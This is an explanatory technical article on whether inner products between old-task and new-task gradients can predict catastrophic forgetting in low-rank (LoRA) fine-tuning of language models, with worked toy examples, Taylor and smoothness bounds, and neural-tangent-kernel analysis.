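# Gradient interference and forgetting in low-rank fine-tuning

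## Fine-tuning, forgetting and gradients

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to give a general language model a new skill, a house style or knowledge it lacks. Fine-tuning changes weights that also store what the model learned earlier, so the model often gets worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the decline is abrupt and severe. Comparing the gradients for the old and new data before fine-tuning may be one way to predict it.

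Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, study the problem in close to its simplest form. They teach a language model 320 associations, each linking an invented entity to one of four answer labels, and choose 64 of them as facts to protect. They then train the model on 128 new associations of the same kind. The question is which of the 64 facts it will still answer correctly.

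### Loss, gradients and a training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The old-task loss, L_old, is the average loss over the 64 protected facts, and the new-task loss, L_new, is the average over the 128 new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only L_new.

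The gradient of a loss gives, for each trainable parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, from θ to θ − η·g_new, where θ is the parameters, g_new is the gradient of the new-task loss, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. In practice, a training program estimates g_new from a small random batch of examples, takes the step, and repeats this dozens to millions of times. Many programs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update and mixes in earlier gradients, so the actual step only roughly follows −g_new.

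The loss on the old facts also has a gradient, g_old, which can be computed without any training. The inner product ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. In a toy model with two parameters, if g_old = (1, 2) and g_new = (2, −2), the inner product is 1·2 + 2·(−2) = −2. Because it is negative, a small enough gradient step on the new loss raises the old loss, here by about 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.01, which is called gradient conflict. If the inner product is positive, such a step lowers both losses. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer between two examples as a positive inner product of their gradients and interference as a negative one.

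The cosine between two gradients is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. In the toy model it is about −0.32. The cosine and the inner product are not interchangeable. A fact that the model has learned very well has a loss near zero and usually a tiny gradient, so the cosine between its gradient and the new task's gradient can be strongly negative while the inner product, and therefore the damage from the next step, is negligible.

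Su and Zhang train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W0 and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W = W0 + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A, which together form the adapter, so each step uses only the gradients with respect to them. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the original matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

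Forgetting is often milder under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two on BERT-base, an older text model, over a sequence of language tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy over all tasks, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they must have learned the tasks less well. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from learning less. Forgetting still occurs under LoRA, and *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites five recent papers that propose ways to reduce it in LoRA and similar methods.

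### What counts as forgetting

The rise in old-task loss is the measure of forgetting most directly related to the gradients, because it is continuous and the inner product of the old-task and new-task gradients is used to estimate it.

Most published results use accuracy instead. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as a model's accuracy on an earlier task at the end of the training sequence minus its accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. A large negative value indicates forgetting. Such an average can hide forgetting, since a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others shows no change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count individual questions that the model answered correctly before training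 and wrongly after. They also correct for chance, because a model that guessed at random on yes/no questions both before and after training would show 25% "forgetting" by the raw count.

Su and Zhang track each fact's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable of the other three labels. The margin is positive when the model ranks the correct label first. They measure it every ten steps in runs that usually last 40 steps, and count a fact as forgotten if its margin is negative at any check.

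Loss, margin and accuracy can disagree. Suppose the probability of a correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.5 while the runner-up rises to 0.3. The loss increases more than sixfold, but the margin stays positive (about 0.51) and accuracy does not change.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models first to label the sentiment of a text and then to label its topic. They split the old-task loss into confusion among the old answers and leakage, the probability that moves from the old answers to the rest of the vocabulary. Leakage grew in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16 of them. In two runs the fall in confusion outweighed the leakage, so the old-task loss improved even as accuracy over the full vocabulary got worse. In three others, accuracy over the full vocabulary ended at zero,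 but when only the two old labels were compared, the right one still scored higher 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A margin computed only among the permitted labels, like Su and Zhang's, would miss this kind of forgetting.

### Suppressed behaviour and lost representations

All of these measures are based on the model's output. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, also examined the model's internal representations and found that they change at a very different speed from the output.

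Luo and colleagues ran their main experiments on an artificial language. Each sentence grows from a root symbol through four levels of rules, and at every level a symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They first taught a transformer the whole grammar, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only half of the expansions. The other expansions no longer appeared in the data, but nothing penalised them.

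The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences fell quickly from about one half to nearly zero. The researchers also replaced a kept rule in the input with one of its deleted synonyms and measured how similar the model's hidden representation stayed. The similarity remained close to 1, its value after pretraining, for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. Throughout that interval, the model almost never generated deleted rules but could still process them in a text and predict what came next.

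Luo and colleagues traced the two speeds to different causes by varying the learning rate η. The time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to representational loss as 1/η². Adam makes each update roughly η in size, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates to a weight share a sign, the weight moves about ηt in t steps; if the signs fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. So the average gradient appears to drive the fast suppression, and accumulated batch-to-batch noise the slower representational loss. In a second test, which supports this explanation, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of already improbable tokens, and the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

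A forecast based on the inner product of average gradients accounts only for the steady part of the updates. If the slow loss comes from noise around the average, the inner product contains no information about it. Even the fast part of the loss is only partly linear. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights, the approximation matched the onset of suppression for the lowest level of rules but lagged behind the real network at the higher levels.

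There is some evidence that this carries over to ordinary language. A small transformer trained on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. Retraining on both languages from step 100 restored French almost at once. Retraining from step 1,000 or later took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had never seen it. These results come from one fine-tuning run per language, and in Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, the same separation between output and representations appeared only in limited cases. Luo and colleagues also removed material rather than adding new facts, and they updated all the weights rather than an adapter.

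In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that of the 64 facts. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the old facts never reappeared in training, before slowly declining. The early collapse came from a shift common to all the old facts, which pushed the output toward the new answers. Subtracting that shift removed the collapse but not the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall kept declining, but deleting a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

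A single accuracy score therefore cannot distinguish a hidden fact from an erased one. Recall here also falls, rises and falls again, which is hard to predict from one number computed before training, because its sign can indicate only a rise or a fall.

### From addition facts to gradient comparisons

The phenomenon entered the literature in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve a one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) and then the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very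 fast, an early form of the distinction between hidden and erased knowledge. For years the usual explanation was overlap between the internal representations of old and new items, and most early remedies tried to reduce it. Comparing task gradients became prominent later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did this in 2017 to detect, during training, updates likely to raise the loss on an earlier task, and the method in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) still uses only the sign of the gradients' inner product to choose which updates to alter.

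### Explaining, ranking and guaranteeing

The inner product of the gradient on the old facts and the gradient on the new ones takes little compute, and it can be calculated before the first training step. If it, or a mathematical bound built from it, could predict what the model will forget, a developer could remove the data that would cause forgetting or protect the facts at risk before training. However, "predict" can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

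The most modest claim is that, at a given moment in training, the inner product explains the direction and size of the change in old-task loss that the next update causes. Testing this means computing the expected change, applying the update and measuring the actual change.

The inner products can be used to rank the 64 protected facts by how likely the run is to erase them. Those with the most unfavourable inner products should be the most likely to be forgotten. A roughly correct order is enough to choose which old examples to rehearse, even if the predicted sizes are all wrong. But Su and Zhang point out that a ranking doesn't show how likely any given fact is to survive, so the fact ranked most at risk may be retained, as may all 64.

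A guarantee bounds the probability that a particular fact's margin drops below zero at any check during the run. It has to hold along the whole path of the weights, including points far from any measurement. Su and Zhang show that a model can be accurate near the measurements and still fail to predict forgetting. They built a first-order model of each fact's margin from small changes to the weights, and its predictions for other small weight changes correlated with the measured changes in margin at 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five preregistered forecasts of forgetting based on this model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the first-order model.

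## How training on new data changes the old loss

The link between gradient inner products and forgetting comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there. If a training step moves the weights from θ to θ − η·g_new, the old-task loss changes by

ΔL_old = −η⟨g_old, g_new⟩ + (η²/2)·g_newᵀ H_old g_new + terms of order η³ and higher.

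H_old is the Hessian of the old loss, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per trainable parameter. Multiplying it by g_new on both sides gives the curvature of the old loss along the step, times the squared length of g_new.

The first-order term has a minus sign because gradient descent moves against g_new, so a positive inner product makes the term negative. Reversing the step would flip the sign of the first-order term but leave the second-order term unchanged, because the second-order term is quadratic in the step. The second-order term raises the old loss if that loss curves upward along the step and lowers it if the loss curves downward, which cannot happen at a minimum.

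Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term and quarters the second-order term, so for a small enough step, the sign of a nonzero inner product determines whether the old loss rises or falls. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves more generally that if a function's gradient has a negative inner product with some direction, the function falls for every sufficiently short move in that direction. The result doesn't give how short the move must be, which requires some limit on the curvature.

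### How small a step is safe

The usual limit is smoothness. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls a function f L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. (L without a subscript is this constant, not a loss.) If f is twice differentiable, its curvature is at most L in every direction.

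Smoothness implies an inequality called the descent lemma, which *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives as f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖². Substituting the old loss and the training step gives

ΔL_old ≤ −η⟨g_old, g_new⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g_new‖².

The right-hand side is zero or negative when

η ≤ 2⟨g_old, g_new⟩ / (L‖g_new‖²).

If the inner product is positive, no step up to this size can raise the old loss. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result that also covers rescaled gradients and replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. A step above this bound may also be harmless if the curvature along it is below L. If the inner product is negative, the same reasoning shows that any step shorter than 2|⟨g_old, g_new⟩| / (L‖g_new‖²) must raise the old loss.

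Rearranging the condition shows that the weights can safely move a distance η‖g_new‖ of at most 2‖g_old‖/L times the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A shorter old gradient lowers this limit, even when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

A two-parameter example shows how tight the limit can be. Let L_old = ½(x² + 25y²), which curves 25 times more sharply in y than in x. The model starts at (0.2, 0), where L_old = 0.02 and g_old = (0.2, 0). The new-task gradient is (0.5, −1) and the learning rate is 0.1.

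The inner product is 0.2·0.5 + 0·(−1) = 0.1, and the cosine is about 0.45, so the gradients do not conflict. The first-order term is −0.1·0.1 = −0.01, which alone would slightly lower the old loss. But H_old has 1 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so g_newᵀ H_old g_new = 1·0.5² + 25·(−1)² = 25.25, and the second-order term is (0.1²/2)·25.25 ≈ 0.126. The old loss therefore rises by about 0.116. Evaluating the loss directly confirms this, since the step ends at (0.15, 0.1), where L_old is about 0.136, nearly seven times its starting value.

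The first-order forecast is wrong because the old loss is flat in y at the starting point. The second entry of g_old is zero there, so movement in y adds nothing to the inner product, even though the step moves farthest in y and the old loss curves most sharply in that direction.

In this example L = 25 and ‖g_new‖² = 1.25, so the safe learning rate is 2·0.1/(25·1.25) = 0.0064, about a sixteenth of the one used. Learning rates up to about 0.0079 are actually harmless, because the curvature along this step is 20.2 rather than 25. Even the best learning rate, about 0.004, lowers the old loss by only 0.0002. With a favourable inner product, the old loss can therefore fall slightly at small learning rates but rise a lot at ordinary ones.

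Such reversals also happen in language models. Ruscio and colleagues describe one update of an OLMo model in which the first-order term was −0.13 but the old loss rose by 0.29.

### Using the update that the optimiser applies

The formulas so far assume plain gradient descent. For any other optimiser, the weight change u replaces −η·g_new, and the first two terms become ⟨g_old, u⟩ + ½uᵀ H_old u. This can change the sign of the predicted change in the old loss. In the earlier toy model, g_old = (1, 2) and g_new = (2, −2), so their inner product was −2. If an optimiser makes the first parameter's step four times larger, the rescaled new gradient is (8, −2) and its inner product with g_old is +4, so a short enough step now lowers the old loss.

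Adam rescales steps in this way, and it also mixes in earlier gradients. Ruscio and colleagues separated each Adam update into a part from the current gradient and a part from stored gradients. They took the inner product of each part with the gradient of leakage, the probability that old answers lose to other tokens. In all 13 runs they analysed this way, the stored gradients raised leakage overall and the current gradients lowered it. The harmful contributions came mainly from new-task gradients that were at least five updates old.

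The stored part can be much larger than the current part. In one run of Qwen3-0.6B, the stored part totaled +11.2 over 128 updates and the current part totaled −2.7. Leakage rose by 10.5, so a forecast based only on the current gradients would have had the wrong sign.

### From one step to a whole run

Over a run of T steps, the changes simply add up. Ma and colleagues write the total as

L_old(θ_T) − L_old(θ_0) = Σ ⟨g_old(θ_t), u_t⟩ + Σ r_t,

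where u_t is the update at step t and r_t is its curvature term. They make the equation exact by computing r_t from a weighted average of the Hessian along the whole step, rather than from its value at the start. The old gradient in the first sum is the one at the current weights, so it has to be recomputed at every step.

The equation becomes simpler as the steps shrink. In the limit, called gradient flow, the weights move continuously with velocity −g_new. By the chain rule, the old loss then changes at the rate −⟨g_old, g_new⟩, and over a run of duration T

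forgetting = −∫₀ᵀ ⟨g_old(θ(t)), g_new(θ(t))⟩ dt.

This path integral is exact and has no separate curvature term. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, use the same kind of integral to divide changes in a network's training loss among its parameters. Real training takes finite steps, and they note that summing first-order terms is often inaccurate. They also evaluate the gradient at the middle and end of each step, and at more points if necessary, until the error in each step's loss change is below 0.001.

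Under gradient flow, curvature affects the old loss by changing the inner product as the weights move. Suppose the new gradient in the two-parameter example stays at (0.5, −1). The inner product at time t is then 0.1 − 25.25t, which reaches zero at t ≈ 0.004 and is about −2.4 by t = 0.1. The change in the old loss is minus the integral of the inner product, which gives a rise of 0.116 by t = 0.1, the same as before. Multiplying the starting inner product by the duration gives a predicted fall of 0.01. Such a forecast is accurate only while the inner product stays roughly constant.

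The inner product falls at the rate g_newᵀ H_old g_new + g_oldᵀ H_new g_new, where H_new is the Hessian of the new loss. The first term comes from the change in the old gradient as the weights move, as in the example, and the second from the change in the new gradient.

Changes in the new gradient during training can cause forgetting even when the starting inner product and both parts of this rate are zero. Let the old loss be ½·25y² and the new loss x + xy, with the model starting at the origin. The new gradient is (1 + y, x), which equals (1, 0) at the start, so training at first moves only x, which doesn't affect the old loss. As x falls below zero, the second entry of the new gradient becomes negative, so y rises. After a short time t, y is about t²/2 and the old loss is about 25t⁴/8.

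In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. They assume that a few sharply curved directions in weight space matter most for the behaviour, that the new gradient is at first nearly orthogonal to them, and that the curvature of the new loss bends the training path toward them. Under these assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The theorem covers only a short period, and they did not measure the bending in real models because it required too much computation. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a starting inner product near zero as evidence that fine-tuning is safe.

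Reusing an old gradient after the weights have moved creates a related problem. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the inner product with a stored gradient is zero at every step while the old loss keeps growing. For example, suppose the old loss is ½(x² + y²) and training starts at (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0). Ten steps of 0.1 in the y direction are each orthogonal to the stored gradient, but they move the model to (1, 1) and double the old loss from 0.5 to 1. A first-order estimate that recomputed the gradient before each step would account for 0.45 of the 0.5 increase. The other 0.05 comes from curvature within the steps.

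The optimiser appears to affect how long a local measurement stays useful. Su and Zhang nudged the weights during a run, replayed the remaining batches in the same order, and measured the effect on each fact's margin. The effect stayed proportional to the size of the nudge until the end of the run with plain stochastic gradient descent, but for only about ten steps with Adam.

### When the old gradient is zero

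If the old task has been trained to a minimum, its gradient g_old is zero there, and so is the inner product of g_old with any new gradient. To first order, training on a new task therefore leaves the old loss unchanged. The second-order term depends on curvature, and a total weight change Δ raises the old loss by approximately ½Δᵀ H_old Δ, where H_old is the Hessian of the old loss at the minimum.

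Much of the theory of forgetting starts from this case. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) expands the old loss around its minimum and concludes that, for the same weight change, a wider minimum leads to less forgetting. It treats the weight change as random relative to the directions of high and low curvature. That assumption looks doubtful because, according to *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), new-task updates fall disproportionately on the most sharply curved directions of the old loss. The 2025 paper also reports that first-order approximations capture little of the resulting forgetting or have the wrong sign.

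The gradient of the old loss is zero at the minimum, but once training has moved the weights by D, it is approximately H_old D, where H_old is the Hessian of the old loss at the minimum. Its inner product with the next update Δ is then approximately Dᵀ H_old Δ, so the inner product can become informative a few steps after leaving the minimum. The same expression appears in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023), which follows an old task through a sequence of later ones. Each later task adds to the old loss its own curvature term and a cross-term with all the earlier movement. The cross-term can be negative, and when it is, the later task undoes some of the earlier damage.

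The gradient of the old loss, g_old, can be small enough to ignore for a large update but not for a small one. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, assume that the length of g_old is at most some small number ε. For a step of length η‖g_new‖, the first-order change in the old loss is then at most ηε‖g_new‖ in size. If the old loss has curvature λ along the step, the second-order term is (η²/2)λ‖g_new‖², which is larger than this bound whenever ε is below ηλ‖g_new‖/2.

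A pretrained language model is often not at a minimum of the loss on the behaviour that a developer wants to protect. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a large body of text. Even if the gradient of that average were zero, the gradients on particular kinds of text could be large and cancel out. For example, if two equally common kinds of text have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the average is zero, but the gradient on either kind alone has length 3. The protected behaviour may also involve a question format that was rare in pretraining. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a zero gradient either, because the loss reaches zero only when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

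Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They tested five Qwen and Llama models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they computed the inner product between the gradient on the questions the model answered correctly and the gradient on those it got wrong. All 20 inner products were negative, ranging from −231 to −116,334. The gradients on the correctly answered questions had clearly not vanished, though the sizes of the inner products are hard to compare across models because they depend on how each model scales its parameters.

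The way Yang and colleagues formed the two groups may explain part of the conflict. A model that favours answer A will tend to be right when the answer is A and wrong when it isn't. Training on its mistakes then weakens a preference that helped it elsewhere. The inner products between old and new gradients could be less negative if the new data were unrelated.

Springer and colleagues' theorem also starts from an optimum, since it assumes that the original model's answers exactly match the ideal distribution for every protected skill. They describe this assumption as idealised and say that their main results extend to weaker conditions. A model that refuses most harmful requests, but not all of them, can still have a substantial gradient on that behaviour. Training on the old task first doesn't always remove the first-order term either. Ruscio and colleagues trained their models on the old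 task for 600 updates and found that this term still accounted for most of the large single-step increases they could analyse.

### The neural tangent kernel

The inner product of two average gradients can be broken down by example, which separates how similar two inputs are to the network from how much it still has to learn about each. Consider a network with a single numerical output f(x) and the loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the correct value. The gradient of the loss on one example is its residual, f(x) − y, times the gradient of the output, ∇f(x). For an old example i and a new example j, the inner product of the loss gradients is therefore

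(f(x_i) − y_i) · (f(x_j) − y_j) · ⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_j)⟩.

The last factor is the neural tangent kernel, K(x_i, x_j), which measures how much a step that changes the output for one input also changes the output for the other. Averaging the product over all pairs of old and new examples gives ⟨g_old, g_new⟩. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so its residuals are vectors and its kernel has a matrix for each pair of inputs, but the product has the same structure.

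If the model fits an old example x_i perfectly, that example's loss is at a minimum and its residual is zero, so the gradient inner product is also zero, however large the kernel. A step on the new examples still changes the prediction f(x_i) by approximately −η times the average of K(x_i, x_j)·(f(x_j) − y_j) over those examples, which does not depend on the old residual. The old loss then rises by half the square of this change, which is the second-order term in the Taylor expansion.

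Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use the kernel to calculate forgetting over a whole run. They assume that ∇f(x) stays constant during training, so that the network is linear in its weights. This is a reasonable approximation for some very wide networks. For one new task, the change in the old predictions is then

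K_old,new (K_new,new + λI)⁻¹ r,

where K_old,new contains the kernel values between old and new examples, K_new,new those among the new examples, r is the amount by which the new predictions still fall short of their targets, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All of these are available before training.

The formula also accounts for how the inner product changes during training. As the model learns the new task, the new residuals shrink and change the old predictions less. The inner product therefore changes even if the kernel stays constant, so multiplying its starting value by the number of steps gives the wrong total change in the old loss.

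Doan and colleagues express the relation between the tasks as an overlap matrix. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspace spanned by the output gradients on old examples and the subspace spanned by those on new examples. If all the angles are 90 degrees, learning the new task leaves the old predictions unchanged. Small angles allow forgetting but don't guarantee it. For example, two identical tasks overlap completely, but a model that has learned the first perfectly has no residual on the second, so training on the second changes nothing. Doan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on forgetting from the smallest angle.

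One measure of forgetting sums the squared changes in the model's predictions on old data, so it counts a change as forgetting even when the new task corrects old mistakes and lowers the old loss. The inner product of the old and new loss gradients can show whether training on the new task lowers or raises the old loss, at least for small steps, because it includes the old residuals.

On Rotated MNIST, a sequence of tasks made from handwritten digits turned to different angles, Doan and colleagues found that first-task accuracy had dropped less by the fifteenth task when the overlap matrix's largest eigenvalue was lower. The theory's main assumption is that the kernel stays constant, but on the MNIST datasets it kept changing from task to task. On Split CIFAR, a sequence of image-classification tasks with less data, it stopped changing after the first task. The Rotated MNIST result therefore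 supports the claim that overlap indicates a risk of forgetting more strongly than the claim that the linear formula can predict how much will be forgotten.

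## How a low-rank adapter changes the inner product

The Taylor expansion applies to the trainable parameters. Under LoRA these are the entries of B and A, so the relevant inner product is between the two losses' gradients with respect to those entries. It can differ from the inner product of the full-matrix gradients in both size and sign.

### The adapter's gradients

Let W = W0 + sBA be a weight matrix with m outputs and n inputs, where B is m by r, A is r by n, and r is the rank. Let G be the gradient of a loss with respect to W, which has the same shape as W. The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, as for vectors.

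If B changes by a small dB and A by a small dA, W changes to first order by s(dB·A + B·dA). The loss then changes by

dL = s⟨G, dB·A⟩ + s⟨G, B·dA⟩ = ⟨sGAᵀ, dB⟩ + ⟨sBᵀG, dA⟩.

The gradient for B is therefore sGAᵀ, and the gradient for A is sBᵀG. A gradient step on the new task sets dB = −ηsG_new Aᵀ and dA = −ηsBᵀG_new. Substituting these into the same expression for the old loss gives

ΔL_old ≈ −ηs²[⟨G_old Aᵀ, G_new Aᵀ⟩ + ⟨BᵀG_old, BᵀG_new⟩].

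A model with adapters on several matrices adds up one such expression for each.

*LoRA-Pro* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step in terms of W. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG_new, while the adapter changes it by −ηs²(G_new AᵀA + BBᵀG_new), a matrix of rank at most 2r. The paper points out that a small enough step still lowers the loss being trained. The inner product of G_new with each term in the brackets is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, but the inner product of a different gradient with either term can have either sign.

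The adapter also adds curvature. Beyond the first-order change, a finite step changes W by s·dB·dA, which equals η²s³G_new AᵀBᵀG_new. Even if the old loss were exactly linear in W, it would therefore have a second-order term in B and A.

### What A lets through at the start

LoRA normally starts with B = 0 and a random A, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The gradient for A, sBᵀG, is then zero, and only the first term of the inner product remains. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that, on identical examples, the first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG_new, while the first step of LoRA changes it by −ηs²G_new AᵀA.

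The effect of A is easiest to see for a single pair of examples. If x is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then G = δxᵀ. (In a language model G is a sum of such products, one for each token position.) The full inner product of an old and a new example is ⟨δ_old, δ_new⟩·⟨x_old, x_new⟩. At B = 0 the adapter's is

s²⟨δ_old, δ_new⟩·⟨Ax_old, Ax_new⟩.

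The output factor is unchanged, but the similarity of the two inputs is now computed after A has reduced each to r numbers. A rank-8 adapter reduces a 4,096-dimensional input to eight numbers. Two inputs that overlap only in directions A discards cannot interfere at this step, however strongly their full gradients conflict.

The faster B grows, the sooner the second term matters. After one step of gradient descent, B is proportional to η, so the gradient for A is too, and the next step moves A by an amount proportional to η². B multiplies this movement, so its effect on W is only of order η³. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves that ordinary LoRA matches LoRA with a frozen A to within order η³. But the constant in this bound can grow with the number of steps, so the result guarantees little about a long run.

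Some methods freeze A. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) keeps A as a random projection and trains only B, so the second term never appears. Its adapters averaged 87.3% on eight language-understanding benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, against 87.1% for ordinary LoRA, which suggests that freezing A need not reduce performance much. *AltLoRA* (2025) instead updates the two factors in turn, so only one term acts at each step.

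An adapter starts with a nonzero B if it continues training after an earlier task, or if its B and A are initialised from the tasks' gradients, as in some methods. Both terms of the inner product then matter from the first step.

### How the sign can reverse

Suppose W has one output and two inputs, with G_old = (1, 1) and G_new = (1, −2). The full inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so the tasks conflict. With a rank-1 adapter where s = 1, B = 0 and A = (1, 0), the adapter's gradient keeps only the first entry of each full gradient, and the inner product is 1·1 = +1. If A = (0, 1) instead, it keeps only the second entry, and the inner product is 1·(−2) = −2.

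With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has the following first-order effects:

| What trains | Inner product | Change in W | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of W | −1 | (−0.1, +0.2) | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Adapter, A = (1, 0) | +1 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Adapter, A = (0, 1) | −2 | (0, +0.2) | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The new loss falls in every case, but the old loss falls only with the first adapter. The second adapter raises the old loss twice as much as full fine-tuning does, because it discards the input on which the tasks agree.

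A full-matrix inner product can therefore wrongly indicate that a LoRA run will worsen the old tasks. The adapter with A = (1, 0) is a counterexample to the claim in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026) that when this inner product is negative, any descent step that improves the new task worsens the old ones.

The sign can also change as B grows. If the full-matrix gradients are the same and A is still (1, 0), but B has reached the value b, the second term is b²·⟨G_old, G_new⟩ = −b². The total is then 1 − b², so the tasks conflict when |b| > 1.

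### A random A

In practice, A is usually random. If its entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/r, then AᵀA averages to the identity matrix, and ⟨G_old Aᵀ, G_new Aᵀ⟩ averages to exactly ⟨G_old, G_new⟩. A random adapter therefore has no built-in tendency to create or remove conflict.

The inner product under any particular A can still be far from the average. If A's entries are normally distributed, then for a pair of inputs with cosine c, the standard deviation of ⟨Ax_old, Ax_new⟩ is √((1 + c²)/r) times the product of the inputs' lengths. At rank 8 and a small cosine, that factor is about 0.35, which is about seven times the magnitude of a true cosine of −0.05.

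The two gradients in the example above have a cosine of −0.32. Under the same assumptions, a random A reverses the sign for a pair of inputs at that angle about 40% of the time at rank 1, 19% at rank 8 and under 1% at rank 64. At a cosine of −0.05, the figures are about 45% at rank 8 and 34% at rank 64. So when the old and new inputs are nearly orthogonal, whether a layer's adapter initially helps or harms an old example is close to random.

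Averaging reduces this scatter. A real gradient sums over many examples and output directions, and each adapted matrix has its own random A. If the contributions are similar in size and roughly independent, their errors partly cancel. But the errors do not cancel over the steps of a run, because each A is drawn at random only once and may change little during training.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use this averaging to argue that LoRA should train much like full fine-tuning. They apply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products. For two vectors, each with squared length at most c, rank-r projection shifts their inner product by cε or more with probability at most 4·exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

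This guarantee is weak at the ranks people use. Below rank 38, the bound is above 1 for every ε between 0 and 1, so it gives no information. To guarantee an error under 0.1c with 95% probability, even for one pair, the rank must be about 1,950. The experiments are more encouraging. With 16 training examples per class, classifiers built from the full model's tangent kernel and from the adapter's had accuracies of 88.3% and 88.1%, respectively, on a sentiment task, and 60.0% and 56.2% on an entailment task, where results varied by about five points between samples. However, these results do not show that the adapter preserves each inner product, because classification accuracy can survive large errors in individual ones.

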